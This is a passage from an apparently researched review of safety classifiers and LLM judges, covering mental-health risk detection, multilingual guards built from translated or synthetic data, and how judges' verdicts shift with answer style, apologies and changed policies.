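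One remedy is to have a second model check each flag. If it dismissed four-fifths of the 495 false alarms and only five of the 95 correct ones, precision would rise from 16% to 48%. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested such a system, also at Sword Health, in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*. A 4B guard, trained much like MindGuard, flags messages, and GPT-5-chat, a commercial model, confirms or dismisses each flag. The second check sends the most sensitive messages to an outside provider, so it gives up some of the privacy of a local guard.

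The study also tested the system on text that people had written for other purposes. It caught 88% of self-harm cases both in prompts from Aegis 2.0, the public safety dataset, and in Reddit posts about mental health. It wrongly flagged 2% of the safe prompts and 6% of the safe posts. Since GPT-5-chat can only dismiss flags, the small guard alone must have caught at least 88%. This is decent evidence that training on simulated patients carries over to real people's writing, at least for single messages about self-harm.

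On 662 simulated conversations, the full system caught 92% of those with risk but flagged 15% of the safe ones, even with the second check. At those rates, if 1% of conversations contained risk, only about 6% of the flagged conversations would be real cases. Ordinary traffic probably contains fewer messages that resemble a crisis than this test did, so the real share could be considerably higher.

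### The Mila suicide guardrail

Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and ROOST, a non-profit that supports open safety tools, released a much smaller guard in 2026. It screens a chatbot's answers for any that encourage suicide or help with it, with young users particularly in mind. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes it as a BERT classifier that reads one answer at a time and can run without a graphics card. The training data is synthetic, and the two organisations published the prompts that generated it. Mila presents the guard as an extra safeguard that doesn't replace crisis support, professional care or human review.

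On 1,200 held-out synthetic examples, the classifier had an F1 of 0.99. Even with perfect precision, that score requires a recall of at least 0.97, allowing for rounding. On a smaller handwritten set of indirect and coded cases, its recall was about 0.89. The classifier therefore missed about 11% of the harmful answers in the handwritten set, compared with at most 3% in the synthetic set.

The drop in recall has at least two possible causes, because the handwritten cases had different authors and were deliberately harder. Testing the classifier on synthetic cases with coded language and on plain handwritten cases would separate the two effects. ROOST's announcement doesn't give the size of the handwritten set. The 95% interval around 0.89 would be about ±6 points with 100 harmful cases and about ±9 with 50.

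Precision on the handwritten set is also not reported, so we can't tell whether false alarms changed. BARRED's students also scored lower on human text than on synthetic text for health advice, but that drop is easier to interpret because Mazza and Levi reported accuracy on both tests.

Distribution mismatch also differs for a guard that screens chatbot answers. MindGuard was trained on model-written messages but has to judge those written by people. Mila's classifier will judge model-written text, so synthetic training examples may resemble its real input more closely than handwritten ones. But a teacher model asked for a harmful answer may still write something more blatant than a chatbot that gradually comes to agree with a distressed user over many turns. Tests on real chatbot answers would show whether the synthetic or handwritten set gives the better estimate, and ROOST lists such tests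 among the work still to do. The classifier's current version reads a single answer, so it would miss harm that only shows across several turns.

### How often clinicians agree

A judge's score depends on the labels it is compared with, and clinicians often disagree about risk. Two 2026 benchmarks measured that disagreement and compared frontier judges with the clinicians' consensus. In both, the judges mostly assessed how a chatbot handled a simulated patient, which is a different task from MindGuard's.

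In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 151 conversations on a detailed checklist, with at least three ratings per conversation. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested VERA-MH, a benchmark from the mental-health company Spring Health. Three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human help.

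| What clinicians rated | Agreement among clinicians | Agreement of prompted judges with consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in each message, Farinhas and colleagues | alpha 0.57 | not reported |
| Risk in each message, Areias and colleagues | alpha 0.60 | not reported |
| Risk in a whole conversation, Areias and colleagues | alpha 0.79 | not reported |
| Chatbot's safety, Bentley and colleagues | alpha 0.77 | alpha 0.77 to 0.82 |
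| Main checklist items, Vowels and colleagues | 89.4% | 94.2% |
| Severity of suicide risk, Vowels and colleagues | 65.7% | 77.5% |

Clinicians agree much more on whether a conversation contains risk than on which messages show it. In the study by Areias and colleagues, clinicians usually first saw risk in the same message, but when they didn't, they were about two messages apart on average. A test that scores every message separately counts a slightly early or late alarm as an error, even if the timing would make little practical difference.

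In K-Bench, GPT-4o matched the consensus more often than clinicians matched each other, but as with FinGuard's test labels, a consensus is easier to match than one person's answer. If every item had two possible answers and each clinician independently got 94.4% right, two clinicians would agree on 89.4% of items, as they did in K-Bench. The majority of three would be right 99.1% of the time, and a fourth clinician would match that majority on 93.6% of items, close to GPT-4o's 94.2%. This is a rough estimate, because real items vary in difficulty and some have more than two possible answers.

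The VERA-MH study compared GPT-4o with clinicians more directly by adding it as another rater. Alpha was 0.77 for the clinicians alone and 0.76 with GPT-4o included, so GPT-4o evidently agreed with individual clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

Some of K-Bench's high figures also come from items that almost every chatbot does well on. GPT-4o matched the consensus on every item about clinical judgement, but the benchmark's 125 chatbot configurations averaged 99.8 out of 100 on them. A program that always gave full marks would probably have matched nearly as often. Severity of suicide risk is a harder test, and the clinicians agreed on it only about two-thirds of the time.

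The judge with the highest overall agreement can still miss more of the serious failures than other judges do. The four judges in the VERA-MH study caught between 77% and 85% of the ratings that clinicians had marked as having high potential for harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha with the consensus, 0.82, but the lowest recall on these ratings. GPT-5.2 had the highest recall, with an alpha of 0.78.

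### Whether simulated patients follow their instructions

Bentley and colleagues also checked whether the simulated patients behaved as their prompts specified. Clinicians who didn't know the prompts rated each patient's suicide risk as none, low, high or imminent. Their ratings matched the prompts in 71.6% of cases, and in 90% of the mismatches they saw less risk than the prompt specified. Training labels taken from the prompts would therefore have overstated the risk, compared with the clinicians' ratings, in about a quarter of cases. This supports MindGuard's choice to label messages after they were written.

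The simulated patients were much worse at controlling how openly they disclosed their thoughts. The prompts asked for low, moderate or high disclosure, but clinicians' ratings matched the prompted level only 36.5% of the time, when random matching would give about a third. A training set could therefore contain far fewer people who reveal little than its scenarios suggest, and these people are the hardest to detect.

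Clinicians rated the patients' overall presentation as mostly realistic (median 4 out of 5) and their way of communicating as somewhat realistic (median 3). They found repetition the least realistic feature.

K-Bench's evidence of realism looks stronger, but it doesn't cover people at risk, who are the hardest patients to simulate. Vowels and colleagues compared embeddings of simulated messages with those from 50 real conversations and found substantial overlap. The real conversations came from studies that excluded users who presented with risk, so the team could compare them only with simulated patients who had none.

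Checking the examples with another model doesn't solve this problem. In *VISHC at PsyDefDetect*, Vu, Pham and Pham (2026) generated examples of psychological defences, the unconscious ways in which people deal with distress. A second classifier labelled each batch, and the team kept the batch only if these labels agreed with the intended ones at a kappa of at least 0.60. They acknowledge that this agreement doesn't establish clinical validity. Both models can match a sentence to a defence by its wording, even when the sentence doesn't serve that psychological function. Without a review by clinicians, the team couldn't estimate how often this happened.

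Adding more of this data didn't help either. The average F1 across classes was 28.0% when the team doubled the size of the rare classes and 22.4% when it expanded them to ten times their original size. The exact figures are noisy because the test had only 472 items, more than half of them in one class, but the drop is consistent with errors accumulating as the synthetic share grows.

### What real conversations add

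*Beyond Simulations*, a study of Ash, the mental-health chat system described earlier, shows some limits of simulated tests. A team that included employees of Ash's developer repeated four published safety tests on Ash and six general models. Every model scored close to 100% on two of the tests, so those tests could no longer distinguish between systems. The other two still could, but none of the four could show how often crises occur in use or how real users describe them.

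The team then examined 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share them for research. Clinicians read a random sample of 600 without seeing any model's verdict and found suicide or self-harm risk in six, or 1.0%. A prompted judge had flagged all six and five others, so 6 of its 11 alarms were correct. This is much better than the 16% in the earlier calculation because the judge wrongly flagged only 0.8% of safe conversations. (The unit here is a whole conversation instead of a message.)

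Ash's own classifier did less well. Clinicians confirmed risk in 80 conversations that the judge flagged and the classifier didn't. If 1.0% of all 20,000 conversations contained risk, the classifier missed 80 of about 200, or 40%. That estimate is very rough because it rests on the six cases in the sample. The 456 conversations that both the judge and the classifier flagged give a firmer limit. Even if all of them were real cases, the classifier caught only 85% of the real cases that the judge flagged. The chatbot itself still gave crisis information in 77 of the 80 conversations that the classifier missed.

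The classifier had learned from real use, so synthetic training data did not cause these misses. One user had explained a private code in which symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts and colours for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier missed it, while the chatbot interpreted it correctly and gave crisis information. A guard can recognise such a message only if it receives the earlier explanation and has learned to use it. MindGuard receives the earlier messages of the same conversation but nothing from previous conversations.

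The study didn't test the same judge on simulated and real conversations, so it doesn't measure how much a judge's accuracy falls from one to the other. A precise measurement would also need more real cases. The judge caught all six in the study, but the 95% interval for its recall still runs from 54% to 100%. Estimating a recall of 95% to within 5 points would take about 73 real cases. If 1% of conversations contained one, clinicians would have to read about 7,300 randomly chosen conversations to find that many.

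## Languages with little safety data

Safety data for mental health is scarce even in English. In most other languages, ordinary safety data is scarce too. The Flames team paid people to score Chinese answers, and the POLLUX team had models write requests directly in Russian, but many developers translate English examples. Of the four systems compared here, LionGuard 2 avoids translation, while CultureGuard translates into 8 languages, CREST into 12, and HaloGuard into 46.

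### LionGuard 2: local comments and a tiny classifier

Singaporeans often mix English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil in a single sentence, a style known as Singlish. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard that the Singapore government uses to screen such text. About 78% of its 26,207 training texts are comments from local forums. Another 8% are comments that GPT-4o-mini rewrote as chatbot queries, and the rest come from public English datasets.

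The team compared six models with six human annotators and used the three that agreed most with the humans to label the texts. It discarded any text on which the three models disagreed. This probably made the labels more reliable, but like BARRED's check, it also removed borderline cases.

LionGuard 2 uses an OpenAI embedding model to convert each text into 3,072 numbers, and a classifier with 0.85 million parameters uses them to produce a verdict and scores for six kinds of harm. Only the classifier is trained on the safety data, and retraining it takes about a minute on an ordinary processor. In an early trial, fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 8B with LoRA took 16 hours on a large graphics card. Llama Guard scored 4 points higher in that trial on the Singlish part of RabakBench, a Singapore benchmark from the same team, and about a point lower on the team's own test. However, every message LionGuard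 2 screens has to pass through OpenAI's much larger model, so a company couldn't run the whole guard on its own machines.

A classifier trained only on Singaporean comments had an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for one trained only on public English datasets. Training on both raised the average only slightly, to 81.5. The gap between the local and English classifiers may partly reflect the amount of data, since the final training set has five times as many local comments as English texts.

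LionGuard 2 scored an F1 of 88.1 on the Singlish part of RabakBench, compared with 69.6 for the best competing system. The competing systems hadn't been trained on Singapore's categories of harm. Native speakers then wrote 391 test cases in Chinese, Malay and Tamil, including harmless requests with dangerous-sounding words. The table gives weighted F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes, weighted by class size.

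| Judge | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 85.0 | 81.4 | 41.1 |
| Google Model Armor | 65.1 | 69.5 | 62.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 48.2 | 59.5 | 58.6 |
| Always "unsafe" | 76.4 | 76.3 | 53.3 |

Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety came closest to LionGuard 2 in Chinese, with 82.6, and in Malay, with 73.1. LionGuard 2's 2-point lead in Chinese could easily be chance, because the test had only 117 Chinese cases. In Tamil, LionGuard 2 did worse than a program that flags everything. Its accuracy and F1 together imply that it caught at most 39 of the 72 unsafe Tamil cases.

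### Translated examples that made Tamil worse

One way to try to improve poor Tamil scores is to add Tamil training data. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini translate their Singlish texts into Malay and Tamil, then trained the same classifier on different data mixtures. The table gives F1 on the Tamil parts of three Singapore benchmarks.

| Training data | RabakBench | SGHateCheck | SGToxicGuard |
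|---|---|---|---|
| Singlish and English (the final version) | 66.5 | 64.5 | 71.5 |
| Singlish only | 50.9 | 45.6 | 30.0 |
| Singlish, with Malay and Tamil translations | 23.1 | 36.5 | 23.1 |
| Tamil translations only | 21.2 | 21.3 | 9.2 |

The second and third rows give the fairest comparison because the translations are the only stated difference between them. Adding the Tamil translations lowered F1 on all three Tamil tests, by 28, 9 and 7 points. Adding English texts to the Singlish ones raised F1 by 16 to 42 points.

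After reading a sample of the translations, the team suspected that GPT-4o-mini translates toxic text poorly. Some translations were no longer toxic, and some missed the context. The experiment doesn't measure how often either happened. The published table also has no Malay tests, so the Malay translations may have been better than the Tamil ones.

The largest drop in F1, 28 points, was on the Tamil sentences in RabakBench. A mismatch between translated training data and natural test data is unlikely to explain it, because Tan and colleagues describe those sentences as model translations too.

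### CultureGuard: adapt first, then translate

Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, had much better results from translation. Their team at NVIDIA started with Aegis 2.0, the English dataset in which Alderete and colleagues found contradictory labels, and produced versions in Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai:

1. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters separates examples tied to a particular culture from general ones. A question about how to rob a house is general, while a request for a joke about Jews is cultural.
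2. Another model, Mixtral 8x22B, rewrites each cultural example in English for the target country. For India, the request becomes one for a joke about Sardars, a common name for Sikh men.
3. Four models label the rewritten example, and the program keeps it only if the majority label matches the original.
4. Google Translate converts the text into the target language.
5. Google Translate's version goes back into English, and an English guard model labels both the original and the returned text. The program discards the example if the two labels differ.
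6. A model also grades the translation for fluency, accuracy and similar qualities, and the program removes those that score below 3.5 out of 5.

The team adapted the examples in English because open models write English better than they write the target languages. They chose Mixtral partly because it doesn't refuse to rewrite harmful text. GPT-4o rated the adaptations 3.74 out of 5 on average, and Mixtral left some examples unchanged or made only superficial edits.

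Step 3 keeps the labels consistent but limits what the student can learn about culture. If a harmless English remark becomes offensive when rewritten for another country, its label changes and the program discards it. The remaining examples show how the same harms look in different countries, but not how people in those countries disagree about what is harmful.

The team added synthetic jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety rules, bringing the dataset to 386,661 examples in nine languages. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA. The table shows the average F1 over eight tests as they added each part of the method.

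| Training data | Average F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| English only (an earlier NVIDIA guard) | 64.22 | |
| Translated examples | 81.69 | +17.47 |
| With cultural adaptation | 82.78 | +1.09 |
| With jailbreak prompts | 83.12 | +0.34 |
| With quality filtering | 84.17 | +1.05 |

Translation accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Each later change is small enough that variation between training runs could explain it. The final filter raised five of the eight scores and slightly lowered the other three. The last row may not show the full value of filtering, because the team describes even the second version as filtered to some extent.

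It's also doubtful that the gain from cultural adaptation has much to do with culture. The largest increase was on prompts from the PolyGuard benchmark, where average F1 rose by 4.0 points. But the score on the English prompts rose by 3.7 points, and adapting examples for Thailand or Japan shouldn't teach a model much about English. On RTP-LX, which people translated and annotated to test for culturally specific toxicity, the average fell by half a point. The extra variety in the training data may have helped more than the local details.

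The final guard scored 85.2 on prompts and 85.5 on answers in its own test set, while Llama 3.1 405B, a general model about 50 times larger, scored 84.6 and 83.6. The guard had trained on the same categories and the same kind of translated text as the test set contains. The comparison excludes closed frontier judges because their services' safety filters blocked the test prompts.

### How a translation changes the correct label

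A translated example usually keeps the label of the original, so the label becomes wrong if the translation changes how harmful the text is. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a guard from the company Astroware AI, gives "kill it in the market" as an example of harmless figurative language. Suppose a trader writes, "We're going to kill them in the market on Monday," which is correctly labeled safe. If a program translates this word for word into a language where "kill" has no figurative sense and "market" means a place with stalls, the result is a threat of mass murder that is still labeled safe. A student trained on such examples would learn to let threats through.

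CultureGuard's round-trip translation check might miss this error. Translating the sentence back word for word restores the original English, so the guard gives both English versions the same label. The check works best when the first translation loses the meaning and the back-translation doesn't restore it. It can also discard a good translation if the error occurs in the back-translation.

The softened insults in the Singapore experiment have the opposite effect, because the text becomes harmless but keeps its unsafe label. Even if such errors are a small share of all labels, they can be a large share of the smaller class. About 13% of LionGuard 2's training texts are unsafe. If translation made half of them harmless and the labels stayed the same, only about 6.5% of all labels would be wrong, but half of the unsafe labels would be.

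A model asked to translate harmful text may refuse, and the program may store the refusal as the translation. The HaloGuard team first noticed this when a Swahili refusal entered their data with the label "harmless". Their filter had missed it because it only searched for English phrases. A refusal stored in place of a harmful prompt would be worse, since it would teach the student model that polite Swahili refusals are dangerous.

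### HaloGuard: translating both halves of a pair

HaloGuard has two versions, with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, and screens only prompts. Astroware's training data comes from a written policy with 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, a model writes harmful prompts and harmless near-matches that share their topic and much of their vocabulary. A request for help with arson might be paired with a question about how investigators detect accelerants. FinGuard used similar pairs, but HaloGuard's pipeline also starts from real prompts, so that both prompts in a pair have a realistic length and tone.

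Astroware at first translated only the harmful prompt in each pair, so almost every non-English training example was unsafe. The classifier learned to treat unfamiliar scripts as a sign of danger and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near-total confidence. Astroware now translates the harmless prompt as well, so that the classifier can't infer the label from the language alone. It also keeps all versions of a pair, in every language, together in either the training data or the test data.

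The proportions still differ between languages. In the breakdown given in *HaloGuard 1.0*, about 45% of the English examples are harmful, compared with 25% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean ones, although the paper describes the balance within each language as close to one harmful example for each safe one. If the examples are otherwise alike, a message with a 50% chance of being harmful under the English proportions has a 29% chance under the East Asian ones. The guard may therefore have gone from too strict to too permissive in those languages. Separate precision and recall for each language would show whether this happened.

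Astroware uses three main checks on the translations:

- A program compares the embedding of each translation with 16 typical refusals in several languages. Real refusals had similarities of 0.85 to 0.95 and genuine translations 0.40 to 0.61, so the program drops anything above 0.72.
- Another program removes text that repeats itself, a fault that affected over 27% of one provider's Yoruba output.
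- A second model checks that each harmful prompt still asks for the same thing.

The third check failed in Amharic. The model rejected 29 of 30 harmful translations that a manual review found to be accurate, so the team turned the check off for Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and similar languages. This was reasonable, but the languages most likely to have translation errors now get the least checking for changes in meaning.

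The team also held out a larger share of the examples in languages with less data, from 10% for well-resourced languages to 70% for the least resourced. They wanted to measure how well the guard generalises instead of training heavily on the languages with the least safety data. This limits the influence of poor translations, but the held-out examples come from the same translators, so a test on them would share their errors. It's also unclear where these examples went, because the evaluation and test sets together contain about 32,000 of the 1.26 million records, less than 10% of the translated data, and 10% was the lowest share held out for any language.

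HaloGuard's best-known result is the smaller version's average F1 of 90.9 on seven benchmarks, measured mostly on English prompts. The score shows that adding 46 languages did not ruin the guard's performance in English, but it is weak evidence of how well the guard works in the other languages.

### CREST: 13 languages for 100

*CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) does not use low-resource languages in training. It starts from XLM-R, an encoder already pretrained on unlabelled text in 100 languages. Related languages tend to have similar embeddings in such a model, so a safety rule learned in Hindi may carry over to Marathi.

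To choose the training languages, the researchers translated a set of jailbreak prompts into all 100 languages and averaged the embeddings for each language. A clustering program sorted the averages into eight groups, and the researchers picked one or two well-resourced languages from each group. They then translated Aegis 2.0 from English into the other 12 languages and trained the whole encoder. The larger version has 560 million parameters.

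On six safety benchmarks, the larger version had an average F1 of 86.3 in English and 84.8 across 11 low-resource languages that were absent from its safety training. Icelandic had the lowest average, 82.6. The gap was larger on Aegis 2.0, where F1 was 85.2 in English and averaged 81.3 in the 11 languages. Some of the other benchmarks consist mainly of harmful prompts, so a model that flags more text in unfamiliar languages loses little or no F1 on them.

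All of these tests are machine-translated. If the translator turns slang into plain, standard phrases, the test becomes easier than real messages. If it removes the harm, the test counts a correct verdict of "safe" as an error. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that the scores can't be more reliable than the translations.

The CREST models were also tested on two datasets with local annotations. On IndicSafe, which covers Indian languages, the larger model scored 81.8 on the original texts, slightly below its 84.9 on English translations. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a collection of culturally specific content, it scored only 56.8, while the smaller CREST model scored 69.4 and the best guard 76.6. The larger model's low score suggests that a model can process a language well and still fail to recognize what offends its speakers.

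Another experiment compared training in a low-resource language with transfer from Hindi:

| Test language | Trained on that language | Trained on Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Assamese | 84.7 | 83.9 |
| Sindhi | 85.6 | 86.1 |

Training on Hindi examples worked about as well as training on examples in the language being tested. In tests on 15 Indian languages, the model trained on Hindi averaged 85.6 and the one trained on Sindhi averaged 78.0. One likely reason is that XLM-R handles Hindi better, and another is that the Hindi translations were probably more accurate. Either reason would favour translating into a related language with more data over translating directly into a language with little.

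The choice of relative matters less than one might expect. On six East and Southeast Asian languages, training on Chinese gave an average F1 of 85.8 and training on Hindi 85.1. Using both raised it to 87.4. CultureGuard's experiments also favour variety. Over 17 test languages, F1 on the team's own prompts rose from 79.1 with two training languages to 84.3 with four, then only to 85.3 with twelve. (These averages include the training languages, so they overstate how well the guard does in new ones.)

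### Why translation helped NVIDIA and hurt in Singapore

The systems differ in almost every respect that could explain their results:

| System | Original text | Added languages | What was trained | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | Singlish comments | None in the final version | Small classifier on fixed embeddings | Singapore benchmarks |
| CultureGuard | English safety dataset | 8, by Google Translate | LoRA on an 8B model | Multilingual benchmarks, some translated by machine |
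| CREST | Same English dataset | 12, by several translators | Whole encoder | Machine-translated benchmarks |
| HaloGuard | Synthetic English prompts | 46, by several large models | Whole model | Mostly English benchmarks |

Translation quality is the most obvious difference between the Singapore experiment and CultureGuard. In the Singapore experiment, GPT-4o-mini translated slang-filled forum comments into Tamil, while in CultureGuard, Google Translate translated mostly standard English into widely used languages. NVIDIA also removed translations whose labels seemed to have changed. Tan and colleagues don't describe a comparable check for theirs.

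The base model probably matters too. LionGuard 2's embeddings are fixed, so training can only move its classifier's boundary between safe and unsafe text, not improve how the system represents Tamil. Bad Tamil examples may move that boundary for every language. CultureGuard and CREST can adjust the language model itself. Even without translated data, the choice of embedding model changed LionGuard 2's F1 on RabakBench's Tamil texts from 3.8 to 66.6.

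The alternatives to translation also differed in quality. CultureGuard started from a guard trained on English that scored only 64 on average, so even imperfect translations could still improve it a lot. In Singapore, the alternative was real local text, and the embedding model already transferred some of what the classifier learned from that text to Tamil.

Differences in how countries define harm are harder to fix with better translation. Tan and colleagues' labelling instructions follow Singapore's list of protected traits, which includes race, religion and marital status but not sexuality. An attack on someone's sexuality therefore counts as an insult, while many other policies would call it hate speech. Both labels make the text unsafe, but other remarks could be safe under one policy and unsafe under another. Tan and colleagues also dropped Aegis 2.0 from their training data because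 it lowered their scores even after a model had relabelled it under Singapore's rules. CultureGuard and CREST both translated that dataset, so even a good translation of it could be poor training data for Singapore.

None of these explanations has been cleanly tested. A developer could test whether the labels are the cause by running the Singlish translations through NVIDIA's filters and retraining the LionGuard 2 classifier. If Tamil scores still fell, the fixed embeddings or the style of the translated text would be more likely causes than the labels.

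### AfriGuard: ten African languages, checked by native speakers

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test for low-resource languages. It covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. However, a model wrote the original prompts. Grok 3 wrote scenarios in English for each country, such as disputes over local politics or access to healthcare, then wrote two safe and two unsafe prompts for each scenario. Google translated them into the local language.

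Native speakers then did the checking and labelling, which most of the other datasets leave to models. For each country, three people judged whether the scenarios were plausible and culturally authentic. Three native speakers also labelled every prompt safe or unsafe. Annotators checked the translations for unnatural wording and changes of meaning, and the team corrected the faulty ones. The test set has about 1,000 prompts per language, from scenarios that don't appear in the training set. It tests evaluators on checked translations more than on native writing, since local speakers might phrase such requests differently.

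Specialised guards did badly in the African languages, where nearly half had a weighted F1 of 53.1 or less. Random guessing on a balanced test would give about 50. ShieldGemma 9B scored 53.1, higher than the 27-billion-parameter version. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful prompts, while the other guards mostly flagged harmless ones.

Closed general models made far fewer errors of both kinds, but the gap between English and African versions was still about 15 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which the team tested through a paid service. The best open model was AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a version of Qwen adapted to African languages. It scored 90.6, more than 37 points above ShieldGemma 9B, so a frontier model could lead it by at most 9.4 points.

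The closed frontier models have a smaller lead, if any, at naming which of ten categories of harm a prompt belongs to. Sunflower Qwen3.5 27B, another open model adapted to African languages, scored 55 in those languages and 58 in English. Azime and colleagues give conflicting figures for the closed models' best score, 55.1 in one place and nearly 58.9 in another. The higher figure is about 4 points above Sunflower's.

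Frontier models have a much bigger lead in answering the prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the answers for safety, cultural understanding and language quality. In the African languages, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 92 out of 100, compared with 76 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 56 for AfriqueQwen3.5 9B. Luna may have benefited from being graded by a model from the same company. These scores measure how well a model answers, which is a different skill from judging.

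Poorly written answers also create a problem for safety judges. Llama 3.1 8B scored 74 for language quality in English but 8 in the African languages. Many of the weaker models' answers gave no harmful help because they were garbled or incomplete, not because the model identified the request as harmful. A judge following the SORRY-Bench rule would count these answers as refusals, so a model could look safe in Yoruba because it writes Yoruba badly. A later version that wrote the language better might start to give harmful help.

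The team also trained a 270-million-parameter guard on AfriGuard's training set and a larger synthetic set that no person had checked. They describe it as competitive with models up to 30 times larger, but the main comparison is with ShieldGemma 9B, which scored close to chance. The results for Tiny Aya Earth, a small general model, are clearer. Its F1 in the African languages rose from 75.5 to 86.8 after fine-tuning on AfriGuard's prompts and suitable answers, without any verdicts. This is a large gain, although the test prompts came from the same pipeline as the training data. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B still scored higher with no AfriGuard training, which suggests that a base model's knowledge of a language can matter more than safety examples in it.

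The guards that the team names do not include LionGuard 2, CultureGuard, CREST or HaloGuard. HaloGuard would be the most useful of these to add, because it was trained on translations into six of the ten languages. The six include Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, for which it had no working check that the translations kept their meaning. Its scores in those three languages would show how much the unchecked translations hurt its performance, and its scores in Oromo, Shona, Twi and Wolof would show how well it handles languages it was never trained on.

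## How trained judges behave when the answers, rules or models change

Developers tested most of the judges described so far soon after training, under the rule the judge had learned and on answers from models of the same period. Once a judge is in use, chat models start to write in a new style, a company revises its policy, and stronger models replace the ones whose answers the judge trained on. A developer may also train the judge further, or use its scores to train another model.

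Researchers have tested how judges handle changes in the answers, rules and models, mostly using judges other than those in the earlier sections. Prompted frontier judges face many of the same changes, so a failure is a weakness specific to small trained judges only if the prompted ones avoid it.

### The same answer in a different style

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models fine-tuned as safety judges: Llama Guard 3 8B, WildGuard, ShieldGemma 9B and a 13-billion-parameter judge from HarmBench. Another model rewrote each of 100 human-labelled answers, half of them unsafe, as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A person then labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels, and agreed with them at least 99% of the time. A reliable judge should therefore give almost the same verdicts in every style.

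The table shows how many of the 50 unsafe answers each judge missed.

| Judge | Original | Bulleted list | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench 13B | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The miss rate on stories rose from 12% to 36% for the HarmBench judge and from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma. Both increases are probably too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain WildGuard's five extra misses.

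The three judges that missed more violations in stories also raised fewer false alarms. Of the 50 safe answers, the HarmBench judge flagged 7 instead of 11, ShieldGemma flagged 2 instead of 5, and WildGuard flagged 3 instead of 6. The story style therefore made these judges more permissive, much as a higher threshold would. Because the drop in false alarms partly offset the extra misses, WildGuard's accuracy fell by only 2 points even though its misses rose from 1 to 6.

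The same rewriting step could produce training data. It left the labels almost unchanged, so a developer could turn one labelled answer into several in different styles without paying for new labels. Eiras and colleagues only tested existing judges, so their results don't show how much training on the rewritten answers would help.

Prompted models are sensitive to wording too. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 general models from 2024 or earlier as judges on 2,303 pairs of answers about topics such as self-harm and misinformation. For each pair, the judge had to pick the safer answer or call a tie.

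In one test, the two answers differed only in that one opened with an apology or used more words to make the same points, so the correct verdict was a tie. In another, the team made the same change to every answer from one of two chat models and measured how far that model's win rate moved. The table gives results for six of the judges in percentage points. A positive number means the judge favoured the changed answers.

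| Judge | Apology, same answer | Length, same answer | Apology, two models | Length, two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | −25 | 15 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | −14 | 13 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | −12 | 10 | −1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | 8 | −8 | −1 |

GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy almost every time, although an apology doesn't make the harmful text after it safer. The effect was smaller when the two answers differed in more than the apology, but a shift of 10 to 15 points could still reverse the ranking of two similar chat models. Length hardly mattered in that test. The order of the two answers mattered most, with Claude 3 Haiku favouring the second answer by 29 points.

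The 11 judges agreed with the human majority on 62% to 71% of pairs. That is lower than most agreement figures in earlier sections, partly because the task allowed three verdicts and required a comparison. Larger models usually agreed with people more often than smaller ones from the same family, but they weren't consistently less sensitive to wording. A panel of three judges, chosen partly for their opposing biases, was more robust than single judges but was still affected by apologies and order.

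Trained and prompted judges therefore share this kind of weakness. The two studies can't show which judges are more affected, because they used different tasks and wording changes. The prompted models are also several generations old.

### A policy that contradicts the usual one

Companies often need a judge to apply rules that differ from those of a general chatbot. A newspaper's writing assistant may have to describe violence, and a bank's fraud team may need an assistant that explains how scams work. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges follow such rules when they appear in the judge's prompt.

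The team tested ten general models and three trained safety judges: Llama Guard 4, gpt-oss-safeguard 20B and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard 8B, which was trained on partly synthetic multilingual data of the kind described in *CultureGuard*. Their largest private test set has 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Human annotators labelled each prompt with its harm category and severity, so the team could work out the correct verdict under any policy based on those two labels.

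The usual policy covers misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. It treats neutral information as safe in every category except child sexual exploitation. The team then changed it in two ways:

- Policy A makes any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe.
- Policy B makes any mention of any of the five categories unsafe, even a question about where to find help.

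On average, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on the multilingual prompts, when over 15% should have changed. In a set of 779 verdicts, that is about 39 changes instead of at least 117.

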